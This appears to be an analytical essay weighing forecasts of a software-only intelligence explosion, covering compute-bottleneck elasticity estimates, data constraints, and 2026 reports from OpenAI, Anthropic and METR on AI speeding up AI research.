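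That is ten times the total for human brains, and most people don't have remote jobs, so the calculation leaves a lot of room for an earlier date. Erdil treated the margin as a reasonable default because nobody knew whether AI systems would use computing power more or less efficiently than brains, and because $10 trillion a year is an enormous investment.

Besiroglu gave Patel a rougher argument based on counting abilities. Over the previous decade, AI had gained perhaps one major ability every three years, such as playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning abstractly. Each had required about a thousandfold increase in training compute. To automate remote work fully, AI might still need to stay coherent over long periods, act independently, and understand images and video as well as people do. But he thought training runs could grow only another thousand to ten thousand times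 before they consumed a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would be enough for about one more major ability.

Patel objected that turning a language model into a chatbot, or teaching it to reason, had taken perhaps only 1% more computing power. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only because of everything developers had built beforehand, and would have seemed impossible in 2015. He thought that independent action might also look simple in hindsight, after years of work on hardware and training methods. This is plausible, but it makes the count of abilities a poor way to predict dates, because it's hard to know how much of the groundwork already exists.

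### How the forecasts changed

Erdil's forecasts from 2025 and 2026 concern several different events, as the table shows.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Erdil | AI can do all remote work | Median about 2045; 30% within ten years |
| 2025 | Besiroglu | AI can do all remote work | About five years, or 20%, sooner than Erdil |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few months, while computing power no more than doubles | About 10% within ten years |
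| November 2026 | Erdil | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years |
| November 2026 | Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The last two entries come from Patel's summary of the November 2026 conversation, and Erdil gave the 10–20% estimate himself. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 3% for any three of them, so his estimate for the near future seems to have risen at least threefold. The change in definition probably doesn't explain the rise, because his November definition, ten years of progress in six months, is a twentyfold speed-up and so stricter than the earlier tenfold one. However, his wording was loose, and he didn't repeat the earlier limit on the world's computing power.

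His median date has moved less, from about 2045 to 2040. The earlier date was for remote work alone, so if "full automation" in Patel's summary also includes physical work, his expectations have changed by more than five years. He now expects quick progress on some physical tasks too, and predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

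## The opposing case and the evidence on each disagreement

Tom Davidson of Forethought, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dwarkesh Patel all take a software-only explosion more seriously than Erdil and Besiroglu do, and their arguments combine into one case. Computers can check the results of much AI research, so AI systems may take over this research before most other work. Kokotajlo told Patel in November 2026 that this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Research effort would then quickly grow by orders of magnitude. Davidson argues that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop the acceleration until software had improved a great deal. Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly as progress speeds up.

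Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

### Can thinking replace compute?

Erdil and Barnett took their elasticity of 0.7 from manufacturing. Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ for various industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these values imply that unlimited research effort could speed up progress by at most 2 to 100 times. Davidson finds a limit below 10 times implausible for AI and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the limit is about 30 times.

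He has several reasons for expecting AI research to be less constrained than a factory. Most of the estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure only the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster-thinking ones. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at their company became as good as its best researcher. The median answer was that progress would be six times faster.

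Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff has too few machines for the new workers, but over a decade it can find other ways to use them. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. They would also have several ways to improve AI, including better-designed experiments and better scaffolding, and it would be enough for one of these to avoid the bottleneck.

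Besiroglu and Davidson agree that the existing data provide little evidence about such lopsided growth, but Besiroglu takes this as a reason to doubt the explosion, and Davidson takes it as a reason to doubt the bottleneck. Erdil's comparison with an army also partly answers the point about smarter workers, because better generals still need soldiers.

Much depends on how suddenly research effort grows. The worked example for σ = 0.7 began with no more research effort than before automation. The table instead assumes that automation multiplies effort by 1,000 at once, and that effort then rises in step with software efficiency. It uses the same r of 2.5 and equal weights, and assumes that efficiency was doubling every six months before automation.

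| ρ | σ | Limit on the speed-up | Speed-up at the start | Time to a tenfold improvement | Time to a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 5 times | 6 months | 21 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times | 2.5 months | 7 months |
| 0 | 1 | none | 32 times | about 2 weeks | 1 month |

At the old pace, these improvements would take 20 and 40 months. So even with a σ close to Erdil and Barnett's, the first tenfold improvement comes more than three times as fast. Progress then slows and the loop stalls, as they predict, but the initial burst could still matter a great deal. The burst would be weaker if AI took over research gradually, because much of the extra effort would arrive before automation was complete.

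Davidson defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in under a year without more hardware, and gave it a 10–40% chance. In this calculation, a gain that large takes about two months if ρ = 0, while even a thousandfold gain takes more than a year if ρ = −0.2. Davidson's range overlaps with Erdil's estimates, and he wrote that he wasn't sure he disagreed with Epoch's conclusion.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies. When computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company should buy much more of it per researcher if the two inputs substitute easily, and hardly any more if they are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave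 them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

With raw computing power as the second input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make thinking a good substitute for compute. When they instead used the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

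The results differ so much because compute became far cheaper while training runs became far larger. Companies bought much more compute per researcher, which looks like substituting compute for researchers. But the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, so the same purchases can also look like companies struggling to keep up with the growing size of experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Their first estimate fell from above the critical value of 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

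The other direct evidence is Kokotajlo's informal survey, relayed by Patel, in which researchers expected a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the compute. With σ = 0.7 and equal weights, the formula predicts a tenth. Lowering the weight on experiments to 0.3 raises the prediction to a fifth. A weight of 0.18 would match the survey, but would also raise the limit on the speed-up to around 50 times. Setting σ to 1 with a weight of 0.32 would match it too, but would remove the limit entirely. One survey answer can't show which is right, but if the answer is accurate, either possibility weakens the bottleneck argument.

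Erdil's reply about benefiting from other people's discoveries exposes a serious problem with the survey, since its question is about one person's loss and the bottleneck concerns a whole industry. But the reply doesn't show what the answer for the industry would be.

### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

A fixed stock of chips can support more experiments as software becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Davidson concludes that both inputs to research would grow during an explosion, which removes the assumption that the bottleneck argument depends on. Patel made the same argument to Besiroglu in 2025. Besiroglu said the logic seemed fine, but that one also had to consider diminishing returns and the evidence that hardware drives progress.

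A better reply is that many discoveries may require experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, as Erdil's argument about scale-dependent innovations implies. If a laboratory's largest run uses 10,000 chips for three months, a better algorithm will produce a smarter model, but another run of that size will still use just as many chips for just as long. Efficiency gains would reduce the compute needed for old experiments without allowing any more of the large experiments these discoveries require.

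Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the argument. However, the larger training runs may also have made new kinds of improvement worthwhile, which could have made up for the smaller number of experiments but wouldn't do so if the stock of chips were fixed.

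Erdil had no measurement of how much progress depends on scale, but there is now some evidence from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues discuss in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues found that software efficiency in pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, had risen about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over five years, these rates would produce a nearly hundredfold improvement at the frontier and an eightfold one at small scale.

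To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability depends on software efficiency A and training compute T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, has no effect until T grows. Someone who had watched A and T rise together would have seen rapid software progress and might expect it to continue on fixed chips, but it would stop.

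But perhaps developers found improvements that work at large scale because they were building large models and had little reason to look for anything else. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so rapid progress at small scale seems possible when people work on it.

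Erdil assumes that the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed during an explosion. He argued in 2025 that the whole economy had produced the internet text used to train AI systems, and that the next abilities might also need data from wide use of AI. His early example of a company collecting such data was ChatGPT, which sometimes shows users two answers so they can pick the better one.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study that he funded and that Jerry Han, a Princeton student, worked on. It compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data had contributed more to progress in pre-training. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and better methods of generating artificial data. AI researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, so automated researchers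 might do it too, and the finding may support Erdil less than it first seems to.

The study covers only public datasets and pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering may be a one-time gain. They are more optimistic about the data used after pre-training, including the simulated tasks that companies such as Mechanize build, because AI systems could help design those tasks. Erdil's objection is strongest for skills that people learn on the job and never write down, because better filtering can't recover them.

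### Will AI take over AI research first?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

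Researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents, and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail, so these figures don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The September report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also notes that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu would predict something similar.

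Anthropic has reported similar changes. Its paper *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but that AI cannot yet develop its own successor unaided. According to Patel, Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In 2025, Patel told Erdil about a researcher who said AI saved him 24 to 36 hours a week in fields he knew less well. Erdil doubted that AI had sped up research nearly as much as such stories implied, and said the data he had seen didn't support them.

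METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, provided better data in November 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

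This is considerable evidence against Erdil's 2025 doubts, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, so the finding can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

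Patel expects AI to go much further because AI research has many checkable measures. During pre-training, developers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They can also measure how many open mathematical problems it solves or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A mathematician may care more about a new concept than another proof, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change produces a better model. Patel therefore thinks AI research suits the persistence and wide knowledge that have already made AI successful in mathematics. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

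One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing the right measure takes most of the effort, because developers have to turn a vague goal into something a model can practise without learning to cheat. Patel replied that general improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. The transformer's inventors, for instance, were trying to improve translation, but their design turned out to work for text and images of all kinds. This pattern helps developers identify a good architecture, but it helps less with skills such as judgement, for which nobody has a good test.

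Erdil raised a broader objection in 2025, when Patel suggested that computer work consists of small tasks like booking a flight. Erdil compared this to saying that everything people do consists of moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, but putting them together is hard. An agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks may still be unable to run a three-month project. But a laboratory can have people plan the projects while agents do most of the work, which could speed up research well before full automation.

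In 2025, Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027. Besiroglu said "quite high", because there would have been little time to build more chips, so most of the progress must have come from software. His scepticism depends partly on the fact that he expects human-level AI to take longer.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to estimate whether AI progress could already accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and in their model it requires that:

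return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

They set the return to research, which is the same quantity as r, at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute has raised the score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

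Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point increase in a model's score currently raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be lower. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

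The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate because it relies on dividing one growth rate by another, the method that gave a misleading r for Stockfish. In one Epoch estimate, software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the current estimate. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

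Some evidence suggests the loop could fade for reasons unrelated to chips. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that is cheap to experiment on. The agents found improvements quickly at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. AI may also be best at improving the parts of training that are easiest to check. That could limit the overall gain, because if two necessary processes each use half of the compute, making one infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency.

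In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the nine economists, considered possible bottlenecks in data, training compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, and experiments, as well as the chance that AI will improve only at particular kinds of research. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
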